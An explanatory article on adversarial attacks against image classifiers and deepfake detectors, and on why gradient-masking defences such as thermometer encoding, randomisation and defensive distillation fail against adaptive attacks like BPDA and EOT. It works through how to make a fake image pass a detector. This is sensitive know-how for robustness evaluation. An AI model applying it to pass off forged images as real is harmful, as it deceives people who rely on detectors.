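# Gradient obfuscation and output perturbation as defences of image detectors against adversarial attacks

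## Image detectors, adversarial examples and what an attacker can see

Gradient obfuscation and output perturbation are two ways of defending an image classifier against adversarial attacks, which make small, calculated changes to a picture so that the classifier gives the wrong answer. Gradient obfuscation spoils the model's gradients, the numbers that an attacker with access to the model would use to calculate such a change. Output perturbation distorts the scores that the model returns, to mislead an attacker who can only submit pictures and read the results. Deepfake detectors, which label an image or video frame real or fake, are also classifiers. The term covers detectors of both swapped faces and wholly AI-generated images. Anyone who publishes fakes has a motive to get past them.

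### From pixels to a label

A digital image reaches the detector as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, or 150,528 values, each usually one of 256 levels of brightness. The detector is a neural network, a chain of sums and simple nonlinear functions whose weights come from training on labelled examples. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) built one in a way that is still typical in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*. They took ResNet-50, a standard network already trained to recognise objects, and trained it further on 720,000 images, half real and half from a single image generator, ProGAN. They cropped each image to 224 pixels a side and blurred or compressed some at random to imitate what happens to pictures online.

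Such a network ends in one number, the logit $z$, which is higher the more the image resembles the fakes of the training set. The logistic function $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the logit into a probability: a logit of 0 gives 50% fake, a logit of 4 gives 98%. A threshold then converts the probability into a label. (Some detectors have one logit for "real" and another for "fake", but only the difference between the two affects the result.)

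Where to set the threshold depends on which errors the operator can tolerate. Carlini and Farid (2020), in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, based it on the false-positive rate, the share of real images that the detector classifies as fake. They allowed 5%, which they thought high given how few images in circulation were synthetic at the time. A detector's default threshold can also be a poor fit for new images. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) adjusted the thresholds of nine detectors on one difficult test set. The accuracy of CNNSpot, Wang and colleagues' detector, rose from 58% to 67%, while RINE's hardly changed.

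Accuracy is the share of images that get the right label. Because a test set may hold many more fakes than real images, or the reverse, researchers often report balanced accuracy. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) gives this as $(R + 100 - F)/2$, where $R$ is the percentage of fakes caught and $F$ is the false-positive rate, the percentage of real images called fake. A detector that calls every image fake scores only 50. Something close to this happened on one of the benchmark's outside test sets, where a detector named Effort called 97.8% of the photographs fake.

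AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (often just AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real image, so it does not depend on a threshold. A value of 1.0 means perfect ordering, 0.5 means random ordering, and a value near 0 means the order is reversed, which rarely happens unless somebody has attacked the detector. A detector with a good AUROC can still produce nearly useless labels. On *REALIS* (2026), a collection of real and generated images, the detector LASTED reached an AUROC of 0.81 but caught only 12% of the fakes at the default threshold, because almost all images of both kinds scored below it. The system in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.915 on one image benchmark and caught 58% of the fakes there when the threshold was set to allow only 1% false positives.

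During an attack, accuracy at a fixed threshold shows whether the attacker got the label they wanted, and AUROC shows whether the defender could correct the errors by moving the threshold. A lower threshold would catch the attacked fakes if they still score above most real images, but if they score below, any threshold that catches them would also flag most real images.

### Small changes and the gradient

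An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the definition that Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use, the changed image $\hat{x}$ must get a different label from the correct one that the original $x$ received, must still be a valid image, and must satisfy

$$\|\hat{x} - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon .$$

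The left-hand side is the largest change to any single pixel value. The right-hand side is the perturbation budget, often 8/255, or eight of the 256 brightness levels. There are other ways to measure size, and all are conventions. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such budgets are a poor match for real threats, since a real attacker may crop, recolour or repaint the image. They still defend the budgets, arguing that a model that fails under a tight one will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer constraints.

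An image's margin measures how far it is from a wrong label, and equals the logit of the predicted class minus the highest other logit. The label changes when the margin falls below zero. For a detector with a single logit $z$, the margin of an image labelled fake is $z$ minus the threshold, with the threshold also expressed as a logit.

An attacker can use the gradient to find which way to change each pixel value to reduce the margin efficiently. Every model is trained with a loss, a number that is large when the model is wrong, and the gradient lists how the loss changes as each pixel value changes. Computing the gradient takes little extra computation. As Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, backpropagation, the procedure that computes how to adjust the weights during training, can also compute how the model responds to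 a change in the input.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why changes too small to notice can have a large effect. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, moving every input by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves further. As an invented example, a linear detector might have 150,528 inputs and weights all of size 0.001, some positive and some negative. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight and can change each input by up to 8/255 can lower the logit by about 4.7, enough to take an image from 98% fake to 33% fake. Random noise of the same size, with signs chosen without regard to the weights, typically shifts the logit by about 0.012 because the increases and decreases mostly cancel.

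Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for a single step to work. Their fast gradient sign method, FGSM, moves every pixel value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y$ for the true label and $\nabla_x L$ for the gradient. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, about three times the 8/255 budget, one of their networks got 87% of the attacked pictures wrong on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The method aims at speed, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) stresses, and makes no attempt to find the smallest change that would do.

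Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps and calculates the gradient afresh at each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, $S$ the set of allowed changes, and $\Pi$ the projection, which for this kind of budget clips each pixel value to within the allowed distance of the original. Since the result may depend on where the search begins, testers usually run it from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues tried 100,000 starts on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture does not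 cover other kinds of attack.

Attacking a deepfake detector is simpler than these general formulas suggest. There are only two labels, so an attacker with a fake needs to lower just one number, $z$, until it crosses the threshold. Carlini and colleagues give the parallel example of malware detection, where the defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. *Ghosts Beneath Textures* (2026), which proposes a detector of AI-generated images, likewise defines its adversary as someone who wants a generated image to pass as real without visible damage. An attacker may also want a real image to be classified as fake, for instance to discredit a genuine photograph, but this appears to be harder. Carlini and Farid had to change just under 7% of the pixels by the smallest possible step to get half of the real images classified as fake, but only 1% to get half of the fakes classified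 as real.

A high threshold helps an operator avoid flagging real photographs, but it also reduces how far an attacker must lower a fake's logit to evade detection. If the detector calls an image fake only above a logit of 3, a fake with a logit of 4 has a margin of 1. With a threshold of 0, its margin would be 4.

Defences are usually compared with adversarial training, in which developers attack the training images, typically with PGD, and train the network to label the attacked versions correctly. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) judged it the only approach, apart from defences with a mathematical guarantee, that had remained effective over time. Its protection is still partial, as the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept only 46% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried.

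### Four kinds of access

What an attacker can do depends on what they can see.

| Access | What the attacker has | How the attacker finds a harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's weights and full knowledge of its defence | Calculates the gradient |
| Score-based | The scores returned for the images they submit | Compares the scores of slightly different images |
| Label-only | Only the final label for each image they submit | Looks for the places where the label flips |
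| Transfer | A substitute model that resembles the target | Attacks the substitute, then uses the result on the target |

Researchers commonly call all access other than white-box "black-box", although what the attacker can see varies widely within that group. A website that reports "87% likely to be AI-generated" gives the attacker a score. A platform that silently takes pictures down reveals at most a label. A transfer attacker may have had no contact with the target before sending the finished image. Output perturbation defends against score-based attacks in particular, and an attacker who has the weights can ignore it.

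There are two reasons to test a defence with white-box access. The first is Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of security engineering that Carlini and colleagues rely on, which is that a defender should assume the method will become known. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for every query, provided it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. The second reason is that the attacker often has the weights. Wang and colleagues, for example, published theirs. Some newer detectors have no trained classifier. They pass the image through the autoencoder of an image generator, the part that compresses and rebuilds pictures, and measure how accurately the image is rebuilt. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) points out that whoever generated the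 fake already has that autoencoder.

Attackers with less access to a model generally mount weaker attacks. The CIFAR-10 network that kept 46% accuracy against white-box attacks kept 64% against transfer attacks. A claim of robustness should therefore include the conditions under which it holds, as it does in careful papers. *Ghosts Beneath Textures*, for example, limits its adversarial claims to transfer and image-reconstruction attacks and puts white-box attacks out of scope.

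### Searching with scores alone

An attacker without the weights cannot run backpropagation, but a score carries some of the same information. One approach is to estimate slopes. The attacker submits two copies of the image, nudged in opposite directions along some pattern $u$, and divides the difference in score $s$ by the distance between them:

$$\text{slope along } u \approx \frac{s(x + hu) - s(x - hu)}{2h}.$$

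Estimating a single gradient for a 224-by-224 image one pixel value at a time would take 301,056 queries. Practical attacks therefore make a rough estimate by sampling random patterns or searching among a smaller number of coarse ones.

Random search attacks neither calculate nor estimate gradients. Square Attack, the best-known example, starts by covering the image with faint vertical stripes. It then picks a square at a random position, shifts the colours inside it to the limit of the budget, and queries the model for the new score. It keeps the change only if the margin has shrunk, then tries another square. The squares get smaller as the search goes on, and the attack stops as soon as the label flips. Gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist, therefore does not stop it.

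Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack on a ResNet-50 trained to recognise objects, allowing 10,000 queries per image. The attack succeeded on practically every image, with an average of 73 queries and a median of 11. Bandits, an attack that estimates slopes, needed 727 on average. These figures do not carry over directly to deepfake detectors, because the perturbation budget was 0.05, somewhat above 8/255, and any wrong answer out of a thousand classes counted as a success, whereas a detector has only one possible wrong answer.

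Slope estimation and random search both compare scores that may differ very little. Slope estimation needs the size of the difference, while random search needs only its sign, which shows whether the latest change helped. Output perturbation is meant to make these comparisons unreliable.

### Why a failed attack proves little

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack within the stated limits works. A single adversarial example within those limits disproves the claim for that image, and anyone can check the example by running the detector on the file. This check is useful because attacks have bugs too. In one of Carlini and Farid's experiments, the changes were so small that saving the picture in an ordinary 8-bit format erased them.

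A failed attack is much harder to interpret, because the model may be robust or the attack may have been too weak to find adversarial examples that exist. Measured robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, is therefore an upper limit that a better attack can lower. The overestimate can be large, as it was for a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports that AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks that includes Square Attack, succeeded at most 52% of the time on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, succeeded more than 85% of the time.

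Zimmermann and colleagues took thirteen published defences and altered each model so that an adversarial example was certain to exist for every image tested. They then reran each original evaluation to see whether it would find these examples. Eleven of the thirteen evaluations failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two. Some weak attacks fail because of poor settings. Others fail because something in the defence, often unintended by its designers, gives the attack a gradient that does not help it find an adversarial example.

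## What gradient masking hides and what it leaves in place

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term gradient masking for techniques that build a model without useful gradients. Its example is replacing a neural network with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new image the label of the most similar training image. A tiny change to the new image almost never alters which training image is closest, so the output stays the same and an attacker has no gradient to follow. A larger change can still alter the output, and an attacker can find one by attacking a smoothed version of the classifier.

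*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives an even simpler example, an undefended network with an added step that rounds every pixel value to the nearest of the usual brightness levels. Ordinary image files contain only those levels, so the network labels them exactly as before, and adversarial examples saved as ordinary files still fool it. But rounding is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and backpropagation through it returns zero. CLEVER, a method that estimates robustness from sampled gradients, would therefore rate this network as highly robust. Goodfellow counts gradients as masked if they are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, whether or not the designer intended it.

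Robustness is a different property. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) bases it on a distance, the smallest change that gives an image $x$ a different label. In slightly simplified notation,

$$\Delta(x) = \min_{\delta}\,\{\,\|\delta\| : C(x+\delta) \neq C(x)\,\},$$

where $C(x)$ is the label that the classifier assigns. The classifier is robust at a correctly labelled image if $\Delta(x)$ exceeds the perturbation budget, because then no adversarial example lies within it. The gradient does not appear in this definition. The rounding step changed the gradient completely and left $\Delta(x)$ as it was.

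*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines obfuscated gradients as a special case of gradient masking, in which the defence's construction makes masking unavoidable, as the rounding step does. Masking can also arise when a model learns misleading gradients in training. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted in 2018 at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly, within the limits that each defence's designers had set.

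### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because some step in the defence has no usable derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a row of digits before it reaches the network. With ten levels, the first digit is 1 if the value exceeds 0.1, the second is 1 if it exceeds 0.2, and so on, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The designers wanted to break up the nearly linear behaviour that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had blamed for adversarial examples.

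The encoding is also a step function. Moving a pixel from 0.66 to 0.67 changes no digit, so the slope is zero, and at 0.7 a digit jumps from 0 to 1, so the slope is undefined. But an attacker can make larger changes. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, can move a pixel from 0.68 past 0.7 and switch on a seventh digit. If pixel values are spread evenly along the scale, about 31% of them are close enough to an edge to cross it in the direction the attacker wants, or about 47,000 values in a 224-by-224 colour image. The designers built an attack for the encoded digits, which left the network with 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues reduced that to 0% under the same budget. JPEG compression of the incoming image also rounds values, so it has a similar effect on gradients, and they defeated that defence too.

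Other defences have a stochastic gradient, which changes from one run to the next. One of them protects a network that takes images of 299 by 299 pixels. It enlarges the picture to a random size of up to 330 pixels a side, then pads it with zeros to 331 by 331, leaving the picture at a random position. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. An attacker who calculates a gradient gets the one for a single random combination, and a change to the image tuned to that combination may have little effect under the next.

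The designers tested an attack tuned to a small, fixed set of combinations, and the network still correctly classified 32.8% of the images it had originally got right. They dismissed an attack over many more combinations as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues only had to average gradients over random draws to reduce accuracy to 0%. They counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image ten times out of ten.

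Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of calculation. PixelDefend, for example, "purifies" each image before passing it to an ordinary classifier. The defence is based on the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie mainly among improbable images. It uses a generative model to estimate how probable an image is, and searches near the incoming image for a more probable one, choosing pixel values one after another.

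A white-box attacker who wants the exact gradient has to run backpropagation through the whole search, and every step multiplies the gradient by another factor. For example, a thousand factors of 0.9 multiply to about $2 \times 10^{-46}$ and a thousand factors of 1.1 to about $2 \times 10^{41}$. In the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use, the first becomes zero and the second infinity. PixelDefend ruled out an attack through the full search, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required, and claimed 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 9% by using an approximate gradient that bypasses the search.

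### Defensive distillation

Gradients can also disappear in a network that has no rounding, randomness or search. Defensive distillation, which *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* proposed, changes only the training. Its designers reasoned that large gradients let small changes to the image cause large changes in the output, so a defence should make the gradients smaller. The method works through the softmax, the function that converts several logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

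$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A high temperature spreads the probabilities out.

The developer trains a network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records the probabilities it gives for each training image. A handwritten 7 might get 80% for "7" and 20% for "1". The developer then trains a second network with the same architecture to reproduce these probabilities at the same temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when putting the second network into use.

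That last step masks the gradient. In training, the softmax divided every logit by 100, so the network learned to produce logits about 100 times as large, which are no longer divided in use. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* found that the absolute values of an image's logits added up to 5.8 on average without distillation and 482 with it. Logits that large saturate the softmax, so the winning class gets a probability of practically 1, the others get practically 0, and the gradient usually rounds to zero.

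Distillation at temperature 100 cut the success rate of one established attack to 0.45%. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified the attack to divide the logits by the temperature again before calculating the gradient, and made two other small changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and changed 4.7% of the pixels on average.

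Varying the temperature provides more direct evidence. In the original tests, raising it from 1 to 100 reduced the attack's success rate from 91% to 0.5%. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, which always succeeded, and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between the temperature and the average size of the change the attack needed. In the same paper, dividing the logits by the temperature did not make the fast gradient sign method effective again, and this result remains unexplained.

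### A fake with a logit of 40

The same effect appears in the previous section's invented linear detector, which had 150,528 inputs, weights of size 0.001 and a logit of 4 for a fake. Multiplying every weight by ten raises their size to 0.01 and the fake's logit to 40. With a threshold of 0, every image keeps its label because every logit keeps its sign.

The loss for a fake is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the detector gives to "fake". Its gradient is

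$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p)\,w,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights. At a logit of 4, the factor $1-p$ is about 0.018. At a logit of 40 it is about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. A 32-bit number can be that small, but the software calculates $p$ first, and the closest 32-bit number to $p$ is exactly 1. Subtracting it from 1 gives 0, so the gradient is zero for every pixel. Any logit above about 17 has this result.

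PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny nonzero gradient would be enough to guide it. Here the gradient is zero, so its sign is also zero and the image does not move. Random starting points do not help, since a typical one shifts the logit by only about 0.07. The detector will appear robust to PGD at this image however many steps and starts the tester allows.

Now change every pixel value by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the logit (ignoring those already too close to black or white). The logit falls by

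$$150{,}528 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 47,$$

from 40 to about −7, and the detector labels the fake real with more than 99.9% confidence. Seven brightness levels per value would have been enough, and six would not. The same was true before the multiplication, when the logit was 4 and PGD worked.

### The argument from hidden gradients

The defender's case has two premises and a conclusion:

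1. An attacker needs the model's gradient to find an adversarial example.
2. The defence removes the gradient.
3. Therefore the attacker will not find an adversarial example.

An attacker does not need the defended model's gradient. Square Attack finds adversarial examples using only the model's output scores, and a transfer attack uses the gradient of a different model. Papernot and colleagues tried a transfer attack against defensive distillation. They trained a substitute on the labels a distilled network gave to their images, then used the fast gradient sign method on the substitute to make adversarial examples. The distilled network resisted this method when they applied it directly, but the examples from the substitute fooled it at every distillation temperature they tested. They suggested that the transfer worked because the substitute had not been distilled and so still had ordinary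 gradients.

The second premise is true only in a narrow sense, because masking removes the gradient that standard software calculates from the complete model. The weights of the linear detector are still in its file, and an adaptive attack can use them and leave a rounding step out of the gradient calculation.

Even if both premises held, the model might not be robust, because adversarial examples can exist even if an attacker cannot find them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) objects that masking defences exploit weaknesses in some attacks without eliminating the adversarial examples. Anyone who finds one by another method can use it at once.

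Versions of the argument still appear. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026), for instance, proposes shaping the gradient information that a model's returned scores reveal, which is close to output perturbation. The survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) treats masking as an incomplete defence that developers should combine with others.

### Raising the attacker's cost

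A defender can accept all of this and still argue that masking is useful. Few security measures make an attack impossible, and a forger who needs days to get one image past a detector may give up.

Athalye and colleagues reject a weak form of this reply. If attacking one model takes one second per image and attacking another takes ten, they write, the second is no more robust. Evaluators also should not artificially limit an attacker's computing power. An expert may need weeks to work out how to defeat a defence, but later attackers need not repeat that work. Athalye and colleagues published code for their attacks, which the next attacker could run.

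Supporting the reply would require measuring the attacker's costs under realistic conditions. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, asks evaluators to include the budget that an attacker who knows about a defence needs to break it. For a deepfake detector, this means measuring the cost of the cheapest successful attack per image, with and without the defence, and comparing it with what a successful fake is worth to the attacker. The operator should also be able to enforce the cost. An online service can charge for queries or limit them, though Papernot and colleagues note that attackers can spread their queries over several colluding users. An operator cannot control how long someone runs a published detector at home.

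Query counts can mislead if they cover only one kind of attack. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports that Square Attack needed 2,847 queries on average against its malware classifier and succeeded 24.3% of the time, and takes this as a sign that the defence demands more effort. That figure means little without the count for the same classifier undefended. A transfer attack might also need far fewer queries. Papernot and colleagues used 800 queries to train a substitute for an undefended digit classifier hosted by Amazon, then fooled the classifier with 96% of 10,000 altered images, which is less than a tenth of a query for each success. The attack allowed large changes, at 0.3 of the brightness range, but the number of queries needed to train the substitute did not grow with the number of images.

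### Masking by accident

Masking can occur in a model that has no defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a voter had marked a bubble on a ballot. Like a deepfake detector, these classifiers have two possible answers. Standard white-box attacks failed on the three convolutional networks, sometimes even with no limit on the size of the change. The attacks failed because numerical instability made backpropagation return gradients of zero. Robustness cannot be the explanation, because an attacker with no limit could replace an empty bubble with a filled one. A loss based on the difference between logits avoided the problem.

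These networks show gradient masking in the broad sense, but the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" doesn't apply because no defence caused the masking. A failed attack on an undefended detector therefore needs the same scrutiny as a failed attack on a defended one.

Adversarial training can also mask gradients if the training attacks are too small. Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier against single-step changes of 0.15 and tested it with changes of 0.3. Attacks calculated on the classifier itself succeeded 10% of the time, while attacks transferred from a substitute model succeeded 39% of the time, so the classifier still had adversarial examples that its own gradients did not reveal. Training with changes of 0.3 instead lowered the two rates to 0.9% and 1.3%, which suggests that the second classifier had gained some real robustness, at least against this simple attack.

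### Masking and robustness together

A model can have both masked gradients and some real robustness. Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had 80% accuracy under its designers' attack, but 30% under the attack by Athalye and colleagues. Masking accounted for the 50-point difference, and robustness for at most the remaining 30 points. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47% accuracy in the same study, so the encoding had reduced real robustness while increasing the measured robustness. Athalye and colleagues attributed this to training against an attack that was too weak.

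Defining robustness for a randomised model also requires deciding how many tries the attacker gets and how many must succeed. The model may label the same file fake on one run and real on the next, so $C(x)$ is no longer a single label. Suppose a perturbed fake has a 30% chance of passing. An attacker who can submit it only once will probably fail, but one who can submit it ten times, with fresh randomness each time, has a 97% chance of getting it through at least once. This choice also affects published results. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network and reduced its accuracy to 0%. When they required ten wrong answers out of ten, the attack failed on under 10% of images.

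An adaptive attack removed most of the apparent robustness of Ensemble Everything Everywhere. This defence is also randomised, but randomness was not the only source of masking. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* plotted the loss around an image and found a surface full of spikes and small dips where a gradient attack would get stuck. Fixing the random choices smoothed the surface considerably but left one significant dip.

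Randomness does not always make gradients useless. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes another randomised defence, averaged gradients over the random choices and found that they closely matched slopes measured directly from small changes to the image. This is good evidence against the simplest forms of masking, such as zero or incorrect gradients. But the comparison covers only the immediate surroundings of each image, and following an accurate gradient can still lead an attack into a local minimum.

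Sometimes nobody knows yet how much of a defence's remaining accuracy would survive a stronger attack. Defense-GAN is the defence that Athalye and colleagues defeated only partly. It replaces each incoming image with the closest one it can find among those an image generator can produce, searching through many steps of gradient descent. Athalye and colleagues showed that the generator can itself produce adversarial examples, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The actual search is imperfect and tends to alter these images slightly, which stops them from working. The best attack on the actual defence succeeded 45% of the time, so its robust accuracy is at most 55%.

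## How adaptive attacks recover a useful gradient

An attacker who knows how a defence works can often calculate a gradient that standard software fails to return. Athalye and colleagues did this with three techniques. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) handles steps that have no usable derivative, expectation over transformation (EOT) averages out randomness, and reparameterisation avoids a long chain of calculations. Attackers also often optimise the logit instead of the loss, which helps when the probabilities have saturated. All four techniques change only how the attacker calculates the gradient, so the finished image still has to fool the complete defence.

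### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Many defences put a preprocessing step $g$ in front of an ordinary classifier $f$, so the defended model computes $f(g(x))$. JPEG compression, rounding and PixelDefend's purification all work this way. Backpropagation runs the image forwards through the model, then works backwards, multiplying the derivatives of the steps together. If the derivative of $g$ is zero, the gradient with respect to the image is also zero, even if the derivative of $f$ is informative.

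BPDA runs the real $g$ forwards but uses the derivative of a smooth stand-in on the way back. Designers usually want $g$ to return an image close to the one that came in, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. The estimated gradient at an image $\hat{x}$ is then

$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}.$$

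The attacker preprocesses the image, calculates the undefended classifier's gradient at the preprocessed image, and applies that gradient to the unprocessed image.

Replacing the gradient of a rounding step with that of the identity function works because an attacker changes pixel values by more than an infinitesimal amount. A function that rounds to the nearest brightness level is flat almost everywhere, so its exact gradient is zero, but over many levels it rises as fast as the identity function. For example, raising a pixel by eight levels raises the output by eight levels, so the average slope over that distance is 1.

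The forward pass has to use the real defence because the gradient of $f$ depends on the image, and the attacker needs the gradient at the image the classifier receives. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding. Even when used correctly, BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack because each gradient is slightly wrong.

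The same method works for a step anywhere in the network, provided the attacker can find a smooth function that resembles it. Thermometer encoding turns a pixel value into a row of digits, so the identity function does not fit. For digit $k$ out of $l$, the attack used

$$\hat{\tau}_k(x) = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\ 0),\ 1\big),$$

which is 0 up to the digit's threshold and then rises with a slope of 1. Rounding it up to a whole number gives the real digit. (The paper has it rounded down, apparently a misprint, since that would make every digit 0.) This is a crude stand-in. For a pixel value of 0.66 it has a slope of 1 for the six digits that are already on and 0 for the seventh, which is the one a small increase might switch on. It was still good enough to reduce accuracy to 1% at half the usual budget.

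### Expectation over transformation

A randomised defence applies a random transformation $t$ to each image, and the gradient from one run is specific to that run's $t$. The attacker wants a change that works for most transformations, so the natural target is the average loss. Its gradient is the average of the individual gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x)), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f(t(x)), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f(t_i(x)), y).$$

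The attacker does not need to know which transformation the defender will draw next, only how the defender draws them.

Averaging $n$ samples divides the standard deviation of the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. Suppose, for example, that one component of the true gradient is 0.1 and that the defence adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The averaged estimate then has the right sign with probability $\Phi(0.1\sqrt{n})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This probability is 54% with one sample and 84% with 100, and it reaches 95% with about 271.

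PGD can succeed even when many signs are wrong, because it takes many steps and the errors partly cancel. If the true gradient in this example stayed the same, 500 steps with one fresh sample each would leave about 96% of such pixel values displaced in the harmful direction, as long as the steps were too small for any value to reach the edge of the budget. In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so attackers usually average several samples at every step. Athalye and colleagues needed only ten samples per step to defeat stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off parts of the network. Its designers had tested it against a single-step attack that used one sample.

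In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) measured how much averaging adds to BPDA by attacking ME-Net, a defence that deletes a random selection of pixels and reconstructs the image from the rest. BPDA with one random deletion per step reduced the classifier's accuracy to 35%, about what the designers had reported. Averaging over 40 deletions per step reduced it to 15%.

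### Reparameterisation

Some defences search for a replacement image before classifying, and calculating a gradient through the search makes it vanish or explode. Reparameterisation avoids this by restricting the attacker to images that the search would leave alone. The attacker writes the image as $x = h(z)$, choosing a differentiable function $h$ for which

$$g(h(z)) = h(z) \quad \text{for every } z.$$

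Since $g$ does nothing to these images, the attacker can leave it out and follow the gradient of $f(h(z))$ with respect to $z$.

For Defense-GAN, the obvious choice for $h$ is the defence's own image generator $G$. The attack minimises

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ gets smaller as the classifier approaches a wrong answer and $c$ sets the balance between fooling the classifier and staying close to the original. The gradient passes through the generator only once, so it does not vanish. The attack took under a minute per image and found adversarial examples with an average change of 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier.

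Defense-GAN's imperfect search alters these examples, so Athalye and colleagues instead attacked the actual defence with BPDA, which they also used against PixelDefend. Reparameterisation showed that the idea behind Defense-GAN was unsound, but it did not break any of the nine defences as implemented.

### Attacking the logit

Saturated probabilities have a simpler remedy. In the previous section's invented detector, the ordinary loss gave a gradient of exactly zero for a fake with a logit of 40. If the attacker maximises $-z$, the negative of the logit, the gradient is $-w$ at every logit, where $w$ is the list of weights, and PGD succeeds. For a classifier with several classes, the equivalent is the margin loss,

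$$L = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y,$$

where $y$ is the correct class.

The problem can easily arise, as it did in a defence based on error-correcting codes that combines several networks, each trained on a different two-way split of the classes. The published code applied a logistic function to each network's output, took a logarithm and applied a softmax, and the attack's loss then took another logarithm. This sequence is numerically unstable. Tramèr and colleagues removed the logistic function and the first logarithm and switched to a margin-type loss, which reduced accuracy from the reported 57% to below 20%. They then aimed the attack at each wrong class in turn and restarted it five times, which reduced accuracy to below 5%.

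Rescaling the logits is not always enough. Another defence assigned each image to the class whose reference point was nearest to the image's internal features. Its largest logit was typically near 0 and the others near −200, and dividing them all by a constant reduced accuracy only from 24% to 18%. An attack that moved the features directly towards the reference point of a wrong class reduced accuracy to under 0.5%.

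### Nine defences from one conference

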